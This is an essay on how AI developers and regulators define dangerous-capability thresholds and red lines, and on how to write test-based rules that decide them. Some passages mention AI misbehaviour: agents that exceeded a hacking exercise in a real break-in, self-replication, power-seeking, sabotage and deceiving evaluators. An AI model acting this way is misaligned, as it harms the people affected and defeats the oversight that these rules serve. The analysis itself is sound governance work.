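Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has thresholds for weapons, sabotage by AI systems and automated research. The table uses the wording of version 3.1, in effect since April 2026. The OpenAI wording comes from its Preparedness Framework of April 2025, which has two levels, High and Critical. Axios reported in August 2026 that OpenAI would rewrite its safety rules, so this wording may change. The Google DeepMind wording comes from version 3.0 of its Frontier Safety Framework, one of the twelve policies that Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) compare in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*.

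| Area | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical weapons | Can "significantly help" people with "basic technical backgrounds" to make and deploy weapons with "serious potential for catastrophic damages" | High: gives novices meaningful help in making a known threat. Critical: lets an expert develop a highly dangerous new one | Gives "uplift in reference scenarios" |
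| Cyber operations | No threshold | High: removes bottlenecks to large-scale attacks, for instance by automating them against reasonably hardened targets. Critical: builds working exploits for many hardened critical systems without human help | Gives enough uplift in high-impact attacks to add severe harm |
| Automated AI research | Could replace all the company's researchers at competitive cost, or doubles the rate of AI progress | Critical: a new model generation in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for several months | AI progress "substantially accelerating from historical rates" |

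Anthropic gives undergraduate degrees in science, technology, engineering or mathematics as an example of "basic technical backgrounds," so a tester knows roughly whom to recruit. But a microbiologist and a civil engineer both qualify, and they would start with very different knowledge. Anthropic gives no example of "significantly help." An evaluator could use either of the two virus studies described earlier as the measure of help, and the studies lead to opposite conclusions. The threshold also covers deploying the weapon. No ethical experiment can follow the whole process, so testers have to examine parts of it and infer the rest.

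A second weapons threshold is headed "novel", but Anthropic's definition never explains the word. The test is whether the weapon could cause damage "far beyond" that of "past catastrophes such as COVID-19". A known pathogen such as smallpox might therefore meet the definition, while a new but weak toxin would not.

A threshold based on how much a model helps people also needs a baseline. OpenAI compares novices who use the model with people who have the tools available in 2021, so the comparison stays fixed as capable AI spreads online. The wording of its cyber threshold is less stable, because "hardened" describes how well a system resists current attackers. If defenders use AI to fix thousands of flaws, a model that met the threshold may stop meeting it.

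Anthropic's sabotage threshold depends partly on how people use a model. It applies to systems that an organization relies on heavily, that have "extensive access to sensitive assets", and that have a moderate capacity for subterfuge. An inspector could check a system's access in a company's logs, which is easier than measuring its capacity for subterfuge.

### When research runs twice as fast

The thresholds for automated research look more exact because they contain numbers. Anthropic counts its threshold as met if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost, or if AI capabilities are advancing at double the expected rate and automation is plausibly a substantial cause.

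Anthropic defines doubling in a footnote. Suppose that in a normal year developers use three times as much computing power and get three times as much out of each unit of it:

baseline year: 3 × 3 = 9 times the effective compute

year at double the rate: 9 × 9 = 81 times

Doubling the rate means fitting two years of progress into one, which squares the yearly factor. Doubling each researcher's productivity would not necessarily achieve this, because research also needs chips and time for experiments. According to its changelog, Anthropic added the clarification after readers of version 3.0 had understood the sentence in both ways.

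OpenAI's Critical level requires a fivefold speed-up, while Anthropic's threshold requires a twofold one. A company whose research ran four times as fast would therefore cross Anthropic's threshold but not OpenAI's. In the same example, a fivefold speed-up that lasted a year would multiply effective compute by 9^5, or about 59,000.

The comparison Anthropic asks for is also harder than the arithmetic. Version 3.0 referred to progress between 2018 and 2024, which anyone can look up, at least in principle. Version 3.1 compares the current rate with the rate Anthropic would expect "in the absence of significant AI contributions" to the research, which nobody can observe. Suppose progress on some index runs at 15 points a year. The rate has more than doubled if Anthropic's staff think it would have been 7 without AI's help, but not if they think it would have been 8. A one-point difference in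 the estimate can therefore change the result, and the estimate is made by the company the requirement applies to, using internal data that outsiders mostly lack.

Anthropic had already run into this difficulty under its previous policy. In February 2026 it determined that Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross that policy's research threshold, but added that ruling this out required assessments "more subjective than we would like". It published a report on the model's sabotage risk anyway. The classification therefore mattered less, because outsiders got some of the analysis that crossing the threshold would have triggered.

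### How far the frameworks commit anyone

Stelling and colleagues graded the twelve frameworks against 65 weighted criteria, drawn mostly from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. A company could score from 0%, for no mention, to 100% on each criterion. A score of 25% means the company partly addressed the criterion but gave few details. Two researchers did the first scoring, two others checked it for consistency, and the group published its reasons for all 780 scores.

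Anthropic came first with 34% and Cohere, a Canadian developer, last with 8%. The median was 18%. On the criterion that asks for numerical capability thresholds, the top score was 25%, shared by Anthropic, OpenAI, Amazon and the coding company Magic. The other eight scored 10% or less. Scores were somewhat higher for thresholds stated in words, where the top score was 50%. A company that adopted the best existing practice on every criterion would reach 54% overall, which suggests that much of the weakness is a matter of choice.

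These scores measure only what companies have written down, so a company that follows strict unwritten rules scores badly, and one that sets a precise threshold far too high can score well. The benchmark is also deliberately demanding. The researchers work at SaferAI, which had helped the Emirati company G42 write its framework, and that framework came third. The grades predate Anthropic's 2026 rewrite of its framework. The ranking deserves less weight than the quotations, which anyone can check.

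Some of those quotations show the wording becoming looser. Version 2.0 of Google DeepMind's framework described AI progress "substantially accelerating (e.g. 2x) from 2020–2024 rates". Version 3.0 dropped both the multiple and the period. On weapons, the company replaced references to "dual-use scientific protocols" and a "self-replicating" agent with its phrase about reference scenarios. On cyber operations, it merged two thresholds that had numerical benchmarks into one general definition. Testers who have the list of scenarios may find the reference-scenario phrase workable, but outsiders who have only the phrase cannot test against it. Google DeepMind did not explain the changes, so Stelling and colleagues could not tell whether it had corrected a mistake or weakened a promise.

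### Risk thresholds, outcomes and the EU's tiers

None of the twelve companies states how much risk it accepts as a probability multiplied by a severity. That is what a full risk threshold would do, and Koessler and colleagues give the general form: the likelihood that criminals use a system to cause a certain amount of damage must not rise by more than a certain number of percentage points. The calculation itself is short:

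expected harm = probability × severity

If a model raises the yearly chance of an attack that kills a million people by 0.01 percentage points, it adds 0.0001 × 1,000,000 = 100 expected deaths a year. Raising the yearly chance of an attack that kills 10,000 people by one percentage point also adds 100. A government may well consider the first case worse, and if so, its threshold can't be based on expected deaths alone.

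Such a threshold is attractive because it addresses what people care about. Koessler and colleagues argue that a limit set in advance makes it harder for a company to persuade itself that its newest model's risk is acceptable. It also leaves the company free to adopt better safeguards as they appear, whereas a rule that names today's safeguards may preserve poor ones. And it lets the company spend its safety budget where it reduces risk most.

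The probability is hard to estimate. If the limit is a rise of 0.01 percentage points, one expert might estimate 0.001 for a model and another 0.1, which are a tenth of the limit and ten times the limit. Someone must also decide how to weigh benefits against harms, how much a safeguard may cost and how to handle uncertainty. Koessler and colleagues think regulators have more legitimacy than companies to make those choices.

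Their compromise works backwards from the risk. A company first states the risk it would accept, then maps how a model could contribute to the harm. It uses that map to work out which capability would push the risk over the limit and which safeguards would bring it back. Testers use that capability as the threshold. Even a rough estimate is useful, because to make one the company has to explain why the threshold sits where it does. Stelling and colleagues found no company that had justified its thresholds and safeguards this way.

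An outcome-based threshold specifies a harm but not its probability. xAI uses "more than one hundred deaths or over $1 billion in damages" from certain kinds of attack. OpenAI defines severe harm as death or grave injury to thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. These figures are easy to understand and compare, with OpenAI's more than ten times higher for casualties and more than a hundred times higher for damage. But a tester cannot observe a hundred deaths before a model's release, and without a probability, the tester cannot tell whether a one-in-a-million chance of such an attack is acceptable.

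Meta tries to connect outcomes to tests. One catastrophic outcome it names is an automated break-in at a well-protected company. A scenario describes the steps of the attack and specifies that it must cost significantly less than the same service on the black market. The enabling capability for this scenario is solving complex hacking exercises as reliably as a professional. The final test measures a capability, but an outsider can follow the reasoning that led to it and dispute any step.

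Meta then weakens the threshold by requiring that its model would "uniquely enable" the scenario. If two companies release equally dangerous models, neither model is unique, and on a literal reading neither crosses the threshold. Anthropic's 2025 policy had a related clause, under which the company might lower its safeguards if a competitor reached the same capability without equivalent ones. There is a real argument for such clauses, since one company's restraint achieves little if the same help is available elsewhere. But they work badly as compliance requirements because they make a company's duties depend on what its least careful rival does.

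Developers can sign the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, to demonstrate compliance with the AI Act's duties for models with systemic risk. For each such risk, a signatory defines tiers by model capabilities and may also include risk estimates or a model's tendencies. The tiers must be measurable, and at least one must be higher than any the current model has reached. This last requirement is a good one because it makes a developer define the next tier before it has a product that reaches it.

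But the Code lets each signatory define its own tiers. Two companies could place the same model in different tiers, and an undemanding developer could set its next tier far above what its models can do now. The tiers' usefulness also depends on how the EU's AI Office interprets "measurable". If it accepted "significantly help" as measurable, the tiers would add little to the existing frameworks. If it required a named test and a score, it would have to approve tests that nobody has yet agreed on.

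### What developers do near the line

Until 2025, models fell well short of the thresholds stated in words, so the thresholds had few consequences. In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with the stronger protections it calls ASL-3, saying it had not determined whether the model crossed the weapons threshold but could no longer rule it out. In July, OpenAI treated its ChatGPT agent as High in biology and chemistry, though it said it had no definitive evidence that the system could meaningfully help a novice cause severe harm. OpenAI took the same approach to cyber operations with GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026, according to the system card released with the model.

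Precautionary classification means treating a model as over a threshold because testing cannot show that it is under. This reverses the burden of proof and gives developers a reason to test well, since a developer that tests badly can't show that its model is under the threshold and so takes on more duties. When a threshold is vague, this may be the most sensible policy available, because the developer can put safeguards in place without first settling what counts as "meaningful" help.

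This precaution makes the classification less informative. "High" now covers both models that have the ability and models for which nobody has been able to rule it out, just as UNMOVIC's "cannot be excluded" could mean either hidden Scud missiles or missing paperwork. Precaution is also easier when the consequence is a filter on chemistry questions than when it is a halt to development. The companies adopted the practice voluntarily, and the wording of the thresholds does not oblige them to apply it to the next model.

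According to Reuters, OpenAI said on 7 August 2026 that it could not rule out that its unreleased model GPT-6 Astra had reached Critical, the highest level, in cyber operations, and it paused internal work on Astra that did not meet strengthened controls. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that the company named Astra its first model at that level on 1 September. OpenAI began releasing the model two days later. The public version refuses advanced cyber requests, and only a small group has access to the model's full abilities.

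Stelling and colleagues had credited OpenAI with a commitment to "halt further development" at Critical thresholds. The release did not necessarily break that commitment, which applies when safeguards are insufficient. But OpenAI's leadership decides whether safeguards are sufficient, including how much remaining risk to accept. An outside reader can tell from the published wording that OpenAI classified the model and restricted it, but not whether the restrictions were enough.

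Other developers have changed the wording. A draft of xAI's framework contained specific capability thresholds. Stelling and colleagues report that the final version, from August 2025, left them out, and that xAI's Grok 4, released a month earlier, had exceeded the draft's thresholds on cyber tests. This timing does not prove a motive, but a threshold hardly constrains a company that can edit it after seeing the test scores.

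Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons raises a similar question. Under version 3.1, a model met the threshold if it could significantly help threat actors such as "moderately resourced expert-backed teams". In May 2026 Anthropic revised this to "better track the threat model of concern". ConductAtlas, a service that monitors companies' published terms, summarizes the new test in *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification* as whether a model could functionally substitute for world-leading specialists throughout the development of such a weapon. Anthropic called the change a clarification, but substituting for world-leading specialists sounds like much more than helping a team that already has experts.

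Two weeks later, in its system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 (June 2026), Anthropic said that Mythos 5 without safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors", but judged that the model had not crossed the threshold for novel weapons. That judgment would have been harder to justify under the April wording, though not impossible, because the weapon also had to threaten damage far beyond that of COVID-19.

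### Anthropic's rewrite of 2026

The larger change had come in February. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis from the Centre for the Governance of AI, the first version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, in 2023, committed the company to pause development and deployment if a model was about to reach the next level and adequate safeguards were not ready. The 2025 version was already more flexible. If Anthropic could not put the required safeguards in place at once, it had to "act promptly to reduce interim risk to acceptable levels".

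Version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy separates what Anthropic plans to do by itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The strictest demands are now in the industry-wide group, and Anthropic writes that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally". It argues that the least careful developers would set the pace if the careful ones stopped. In a personal commentary, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), Holden Karnofsky expected some readers to be upset by the move away from hard commitments, and pointed out that Anthropic had always been able to revise the policy.

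The requirement also changed from fixed safety levels with set measures to a "strong argument", which a developer whose model reaches a threshold should make to show that the model will not cause the harm in question. Anthropic acknowledges that it cannot yet specify which tests will show that a threshold has been passed, and that companies may differ greatly on what makes a good argument. It would like third parties to judge these arguments. This approach may be the best anyone can do for abilities that do not exist yet, but until there is an outside judge, each developer decides whether its own argument is strong enough.

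The older style of requirement, which included specific numbers, has some merit, even though Anthropic sometimes failed to meet it. In October 2024, Anthropic reported that it had completed one round of tests three days after a three-month deadline. It could identify the lapse only because the rule contained a number. The company then extended the interval to six months, arguing that rushing made the tests worse. Anyone could see both the missed deadline and the loosened rule, but it would be much harder to show that a company had broken a requirement to make a strong argument.

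Anthropic has revised its *Responsible Scaling Policy* many times. Version 3.4 took effect on 8 July 2026, the fifth version in less than five months. Anthropic logs its revisions and explains most of them, which is more than some competitors do. A regulator that wrote such a policy into law would still have to decide whether the law referred to the text as of a certain date or to each new version the company publishes.

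### Who should write the thresholds

Few experts want to leave that to the companies. For *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems*, Schuett, Choi and colleagues (2025) invited 379 people in the autumn of 2024, and 166 took part. Most of those invited belonged to an OECD network of AI experts, and the rest were other AI researchers. Participants rated 98 statements from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree).

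| Who should set thresholds | Average rating |
|---|---|
| Panels of governments, companies, academics, civil society and affected people | 1.08 |
| Governments and companies together | −0.03 |
| Governments alone | −0.42 |
| Companies now, governments later | −1.03 |
| Companies alone | −1.43 |

Oddly, in the third and fourth rows from the top, the arrangement closest to present practice is rated well below one that hardly exists. The participants agreed most strongly, at 1.56, that outsiders should be able to verify thresholds. They agreed much less that thresholds should be at least partly quantitative, which averaged 0.62, and about a third of those who rated that statement neither agreed nor disagreed. These views are compatible, since an outsider can verify some things without a number, such as whether a model copied itself to another machine. It is harder to see how an outsider could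 verify "significant help" without one.

Survey respondents favoured basing capability thresholds on threat models, which trace how a system could lead to harm (1.05), over studies of human uplift (0.61) or risk thresholds (0.54). They wanted risk thresholds to inform release decisions (1.22) but were neutral (0.00) on a strict rule against releasing any model that exceeds them. Koessler and colleagues, including Schuett, who led the survey, give similar advice.

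Private-sector respondents were less convinced than the others that weak tests make capability thresholds hard to set, and less supportive of notifying an independent public body when a model exceeds one. Every private-sector average in that comparison is a multiple of one-twelfth, which suggests that it is based on about a dozen people. Schuett and colleagues acknowledge that the survey had no question about whether thresholds are a good idea. Respondents also answered before any developer had made a precautionary classification of the kind described above.

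### Red lines

A model that crosses a capability threshold is usually still allowed if it has adequate safeguards. Schuett and colleagues use "red line" for a capability that is unacceptable whatever the safeguards, though they note the term has no agreed definition. OpenAI could release Astra, for example, because its framework permits dangerous cyber abilities behind restrictions. A red line at the same point would have forbidden the model to everyone, including defenders who might use it to repair software.

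The best-known list comes from the International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of meetings between Western and Chinese scientists. Their statement of March 2024 proposed that no AI system should:

- be capable of making copies of itself, or of improving itself, unless people have expressly approved this and helped
- take actions to "unduly increase its power and influence"
- substantially increase anyone's ability to design weapons of mass destruction, or violate the biological or chemical weapons conventions
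- be able to carry out cyberattacks by itself that result in serious financial losses or equivalent harm
- be able to consistently mislead its designers or regulators about whether it could or would cross the other lines

The list mixes abilities with behaviour. A tester can check whether a model can copy itself in a closed network, and the result is fairly clear if the drafter has defined "copy" and "human assistance". "Self-improvement" needs more care because developers already use models to help train their successors, so the line depends on how much human approval each step requires. To apply "unduly", someone has to decide how much power is too much. The weapons conventions bind states, so a drafter would need to specify what a model has to do to violate one.

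The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 shows how the wording of the scientists' red line on cyberattacks could lead to months of legal argument. An inspector would have to decide how large a loss is "serious", and whether OpenAI's agents, which had been set a hacking exercise and went beyond it, were acting autonomously.

Deception is the hardest of the five to verify, because a system that was very good at it would appear honest when tested. An inspector who finds no deception can't tell whether the system is honest or has fooled them. Weapons inspectors in Iraq also had trouble proving a negative, but an AI system, unlike missing anthrax, could adapt its behaviour to the inspectors' methods.

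At their Shanghai meeting in July 2025, the scientists tried to make the idea more precise by asking for specific, verifiable red lines that account for both what a system can do and how inclined it is to do it. A model that could copy itself but never tries to would not cross such a line. However, inspectors would also have to measure inclination, which may change with the wording of a prompt.

The Global Call for AI Red Lines, the most prominent campaign of its kind, urged governments to agree on "clear and verifiable" red lines, with robust enforcement, by the end of 2026. The French Center for AI Safety, The Future Society and a research centre at Berkeley launched it during the UN General Assembly in September 2025. More than 200 prominent people signed at the launch, including Nobel laureates and former heads of state. The organizers offered examples of red lines, such as AI control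 of nuclear weapons and self-replication, but argued that governments must negotiate the exact wording.

They have a point, because a text drafted by campaigners would have attracted fewer signatures, and states rarely accept definitions they did not help write. Arms control history also gives them some support. The United States and the Soviet Union signed the ABM Treaty in 1972 without agreeing what "tested in an ABM mode" meant, and settled on a fuller definition six years later.

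Critics reply that nothing has been agreed without specific wording. Two governments can both endorse a ban on AI that helps to make weapons of mass destruction, while one means a model that explains a synthesis and the other means a model that runs the laboratory. The Security Council's experience with Iraq is a warning against leaving the wording for later, because it promised precise tasks that arrived only as the invasion began. The critics seem right that the signatures are worth very little as a requirement. The call could still have succeeded in getting governments to start drafting, and whether they had done so by its deadline is a fair test.

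By early October 2026, with less than three months left, no such agreement had been announced. The closest development was a US–China dialogue on AI that Axios reported in September. It includes a channel for incidents, and its next exchange was due by November. Also in September, President Trump signed an accord with six technology companies, which the Associated Press reported is voluntary and covers internal controls and outside auditors. As reported, neither the dialogue nor the accord names a capability that no AI system may have.

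## Writing a requirement as a test on specified tasks

Requirements are easier to check when drafters replace phrases such as "significantly help" with tasks that a model either completes or doesn't. In February 2025, the Frontier Model Forum still listed how to determine whether a model has crossed a threshold as an open question. Evaluators have since built many of the tests needed to answer it, particularly for hacking. But a requirement must also state how test results determine whether a model has crossed the threshold, because the same scores can support opposite conclusions.

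### From a threat to a pass mark

Like Koessler and colleagues, safety engineers often work backwards from the harm. In 1975 a study of American nuclear reactors broke a catastrophic failure into smaller events that engineers could observe, and assigned each a probability. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) takes that study as an inspiration for AI. RAND's *Biosecurity in the Age of AI* (2026), an interview with the head of the American research organization's work on AI and biotechnology, outlines the stages of a biological attack. An attacker has to obtain materials, design, build and test an agent, then turn it into a weapon and release it.

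If each stage depends on the one before, the probability that an attempt succeeds is a product:

P = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₖ

Each p is the probability of completing a stage after completing the earlier ones. In a hypothetical three-stage pathway, attackers complete the stages 90%, 50% and 4% of the time, so 1.8% of attempts succeed. A model that guaranteed success at the first stage would raise the overall success rate to only 2%, while one that raised the last stage from 4% to 40% would raise it to 18%. The tasks should therefore come mostly from the stages where attackers now fail most often.

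Specialists disagree about which stages those are. *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* (Jia, Bostock and Mak, 2026), written for the biosecurity group SecureBio, argues that the field risks relying too much on attackers' lack of laboratory experience, because the simplest route to misuse needs only basic skills. If so, a test built around an advanced procedure could clear a model that helps with simpler ones. Drafters also have no finished set of pathways to borrow. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) reports that methods for anticipating misuse are immature and most organizations do not systematically list misuse scenarios.

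Suppose the drafter decides to test one stage of an attack on a company, in which the attacker spreads through its network after getting in. The task could be to take over a simulated network, since two examiners would record the same result. The human comparison could be the time an expert would need or, if the rule concerns help to people, the success of a group working without the model. The drafter would then set a pass mark, such as takeover in half of all runs, and the number of runs. *AgentCyberRange* (2026), which presents an open set of simulated networks, reports that results vary widely between runs, so a developer free to choose the number could stop after a few lucky ones.

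### Four kinds of test

| Test | What evaluators do | Cost and speed | Closeness to the harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question benchmark | Put fixed questions to a model | Cheap and fast to repeat | Low, because nobody has to carry out the answers |
| Simulated exercise | Let a model act in a mock environment | Months to build, then hours per run | Higher, though often without defenders |
| Task time horizon | Give a model many tasks of known difficulty for people | Needs experts' time once, then cheap to repeat | Depends on the tasks |
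| Human uplift trial | Compare people working with and without a model | Months, with paid participants | Highest for misuse by people, but still partial |

Question benchmarks suit a regulator who wants to screen every new model, but they can mislead about how much a model would help a novice. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) points out that experts write the questions in technical language, whereas a novice may not know what to ask or may not notice a wrong answer.

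Simulated exercises avoid part of this problem because the model has to act. The hardest published example comes from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates advanced models. The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) reports that AISI spent five months designing, building and securing Zero Energy, a mock network of a research company. Running the exercise takes far less time, with a median of 15.4 hours and $168 for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range* (2026). But the network had no security staff to respond to the intrusion and used none of the cloud services that most real companies depend on.

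A single exercise gives little information about models that always fail it or always pass it, so a large set of graded tasks is more informative. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by Irregular, a company that tests models for developers, reports that GPT-6 Astra solved 86 of 226 hacking challenges and the older GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34. A requirement could set its pass mark anywhere between those scores.

A task time horizon summarises a model's performance on such a set in one number. In AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, evaluators assign each task the time an expert would take, fit the model's success rate against that time, and find the task length at which it succeeds 80% of the time. Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon was 16 minutes, with a cap of 2.5 million tokens per task. A legislator might like this number because it resembles a missile's range in kilometres, and a law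 could require safeguards for models with a horizon above, say, one working day.

However, only six of AISI's tasks take an expert eight hours or more, and few people have been timed attempting them. By May 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was completing all six every time. Without the token cap, models succeed so often that AISI can't calculate a horizon. Evaluators could still show that such a model had passed an eight-hour threshold, but not whether it had passed a forty-hour one.

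### The laboratory trial

Human uplift trials measure how much better people do with a model, which is what worded thresholds on biological weapons are about. The laboratory trial mentioned earlier, which Hong and colleagues ran between June and August 2025, is the largest public trial of novices in dual-use biology. They randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to two groups. One group of 77 could use the leading models of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI as well as the internet, and the other 76 had only the internet. Participants had 39 four-hour sessions for five tasks that together model the production of a virus from a known genetic sequence. Nobody taught them the methods, and the staff who judged their samples did not know which group had produced them.

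The main outcome was whether a participant completed the three core tasks. Four people in the model group did (5.2%), compared with five in the internet group (6.6%). The ratio of the two rates is 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. If the true rate for novices with only the internet is 6.6%, that interval is consistent with a rate of about 1.6% to 17% for novices with a model.

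Suppose a law required safeguards for any model that "at least doubles" the rate at which novices complete the work. A regulator who had to prove the doubling would fail because the model group did slightly worse, and a developer who had to disprove it would also fail because a ratio of 2 lies well inside the interval. If the law said "at least triples", the developer could disprove it, though only for these models under these conditions. If it said "significantly increases", lawyers could argue about whether "significantly" meant a large effect or a statistically detectable one.

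The interval is wide because so few people finished. Hong and colleagues had planned for completion rates of 18.8% without a model and 40.4% with one. By the standard formula, a trial with an 80% chance of detecting a doubling from 6.6% would need roughly 320 people in each group, about four times as many as took part. A requirement that used this trial as its test would therefore need many more participants or an easier task.

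Other measures from the same trial look better for the models. In the cell culture task, 68.8% of the model group succeeded, against 55.3% of the internet group, a difference just short of the usual standard for statistical significance. The model group was also ahead at 21 of the 22 tracked steps. After seeing the results, the researchers estimated a combined improvement across tasks of about 1.4 times, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62. The clause has to name one outcome in advance, because a regulator allowed to pick among them afterwards could justify nearly any verdict. Even in this careful trial, the researchers changed a threshold after it ended, lowering the amount of virus that counted as success in one task to a fifth of the original figure. They did so before learning who had been in which group, but a developer judging its own model would usually know which result a change favoured.

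The result also became outdated quickly, because the newer models of 2026 no longer make several of the mistakes found in the advice participants received. In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) reread the participants' conversations and notebooks for SecureBio and RAND. The original analysis recorded that 56 of the 60 people in the model group who ordered materials for one task had asked for the right ones. But many had also ordered wrong ones, and only 29 went on to use a combination and method that could have worked. Of those 29, 12 (41%) succeeded, which suggests that bad advice from the models held novices back as well as poor lab technique. However, Rodriguez and colleagues can't tell whether the people who chose wrongly would have failed later anyway.

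Results that go out of date this quickly are a serious weakness in a rule about releasing models. OpenAI and Anthropic each released a new model during the eight-week trial, and the results appeared six months after it ended. Trials like this seem more useful for checking whether a cheaper test predicts how much a model really helps people than for deciding whether to release each model.

### A clause based on a simulated attack

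AISI's 32-step exercise, The Last Ones, is a better candidate for a release rule. It simulates an attack on a company's network, from first exploration to complete takeover, and *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* estimates that it would take people 20 hours. In April 2026 Mythos Preview became the first model to finish the exercise, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts with a budget of 100 million tokens each. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. In May, AISI reported that a later version of Mythos Preview finished in 6 of 10 attempts.

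A drafter might turn this into the following clause: a model is over the threshold if it completes all 32 steps of the named exercise, starting with network access and working without human help, within 100 million tokens, in at least 50% of runs. Every part of this clause can be looked up or counted except the percentage. The clause doesn't specify whether "50%" refers to the success rate in the sampled runs or to the model's underlying success rate, which ten runs can only estimate.

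A confidence interval gives the range of underlying success rates that fit the sample. For 3 successes in 10, the exact 95% interval runs from about 7% to about 65%. A model with a 7% success rate would score 3 or more about 2.5% of the time, and a model with a 65% success rate would score 3 or fewer about 2.5% of the time. The clause could use the observed score, the lower end of the interval or the upper end.

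| Result | Exact 95% interval | Over if the score is at least 50% | Over if the lower end is at least 50% | Over unless the upper end is below 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 of 10 | 7–65% | No | No | Yes |
| 6 of 10 | 26–88% | Yes | No | Yes |

The choice of rule determines who bears the burden of proof. Under the lower-end rule, a regulator must show that the model is over the threshold, which would take at least 9 successes in 10. Under the upper-end rule, the developer must show that the model is under the threshold, which would take no more than 1 success. A result of 2 to 8 successes is inconclusive.

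Using the observed score avoids that wide middle, but at a price. A model with a true rate of 60% would score 4 or fewer in about one batch of ten out of six and escape. A model with a true rate of 40% would score 5 or more in over a third of batches and face duties it should not have. The two results for Mythos Preview are less different than they look, too. If both versions had a true rate of 45%, chance would still separate two batches of ten by three or more successes about a quarter of the time. (That doesn't mean the later version was no better, since it also finished an exercise that had defeated the earlier one.)

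More runs narrow the interval. With 30 successes in 100, a model would be under the line by all three rules. With 60 in 100, the lower end would be 49.7%, so the regulator would narrowly fail to prove its case. Neither interval rule could work if a clause allowed only five runs, because even five successes give a lower end of 48%, and five failures give an upper end of 52%. The upper-end rule, like precautionary classification, therefore gives a developer a reason to test more.

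Government evaluators already report intervals. NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint British and American evaluation, charts each model's success rate with a 95% interval. Requiring them would therefore add little work for evaluators. Most of the work would fall on legislators, who rarely write statistical rules into a statute but could leave them to a technical annex.

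The 50% pass mark is also open to question. An employer might want an assistant that succeeds most of the time, but a criminal who can easily try again can use one that succeeds much less often. At a success rate of 30%, five independent attempts give an 83% chance of at least one success. A lower pass mark makes sense if failures have no consequences for the attacker, as in The Last Ones, where models face no penalty for setting off alarms. Against a defended network, the first failure might alert the victim, so a drafter could justify a higher mark.

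Later in the year, the results were so one-sided that the choice of rule made no difference. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both models took over the harder network in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol never did. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* gives the counts as 11 of 11 for GPT-6 Astra and 12 of 12 for GPT-6.2 Astra. The lower ends of the exact confidence intervals are about 72% and 74%, so each model would be over a 50% line under any of the three rules. The wording of the rule changes the result only while models' success rates are in the middle of the scale, but that is also when a regulator still has time to act.

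### Ruling a capability out

A developer may want to show that a model practically never succeeds. If its true success rate is p, the probability of n failures in a row is

(1 − p)ⁿ

To exclude a rate of 10% at 95% confidence, the developer needs enough failures that a model with that rate would produce them less than 5% of the time:

0.9ⁿ ≤ 0.05, which gives n = 29

For a rate of 1%, the same calculation gives 299 runs. Ten failures in a row exclude only rates above about 26%. If one run succeeds, the developer would need 46 runs in total to exclude a rate of 10%.

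These figures put the whole 5% error allowance on one side, since the developer cares only about the upper limit. The intervals in the table split it between two sides, which raises the number of runs needed to exclude a rate of 10% from 29 to 36. If a clause requires only "95% confidence", a developer and a regulator could disagree about whether 29 runs are enough.

The median cost of a GPT-6.2 Astra run on Zero Energy is $168. At that price, 29 runs would cost about $5,000 and 299 about $50,000, which large developers can easily afford for one exercise. A human trial with 299 attempts would need 299 trained novices and a laboratory. An attacker whose model succeeds 1% of the time would also have a 95% chance of at least one success in 299 attempts, so whether 1% is low enough depends on whether anyone could make that many attempts unnoticed.

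The formula assumes independent runs. If a confusing instruction or a broken tool stops the model every time, 299 failures are little better evidence than one. Mythos Preview's first failure on Cooling Tower, AISI's exercise about attacking industrial equipment, illustrates the problem. The model got stuck on the ordinary computer systems, so AISI warned that the result did not necessarily show weakness at attacking the industrial ones. Within weeks, the later version completed the exercise in 3 of 10 attempts. A clause can reduce the problem by requiring runs on several versions of a task, and it should state the conclusion no more broadly than the evidence supports. For example, 29 failures show only that the model tested, with the setup used, probably succeeds at that exercise less than 10% of the time.

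### Dangers outside the list

Critics of task lists object that a model can pass every listed test and still be dangerous. Jackson and colleagues point out that the nuclear precedent applies poorly to general-purpose models because nobody can list all the ways such a model may fail. Similarly, a list based on Iraq's 1991 declarations would have left out biological weapons.

Zero Energy gives this objection some support. AISI had not planted a route through the network, so the models found their own by experimenting and by building or repairing tools. Help Net Security reports that none of AISI's earlier exercises had produced such behaviour. An exercise with a planted route measures whether a model can find that route, so a list of only such exercises would have missed the more worrying ability to find one that nobody planted.

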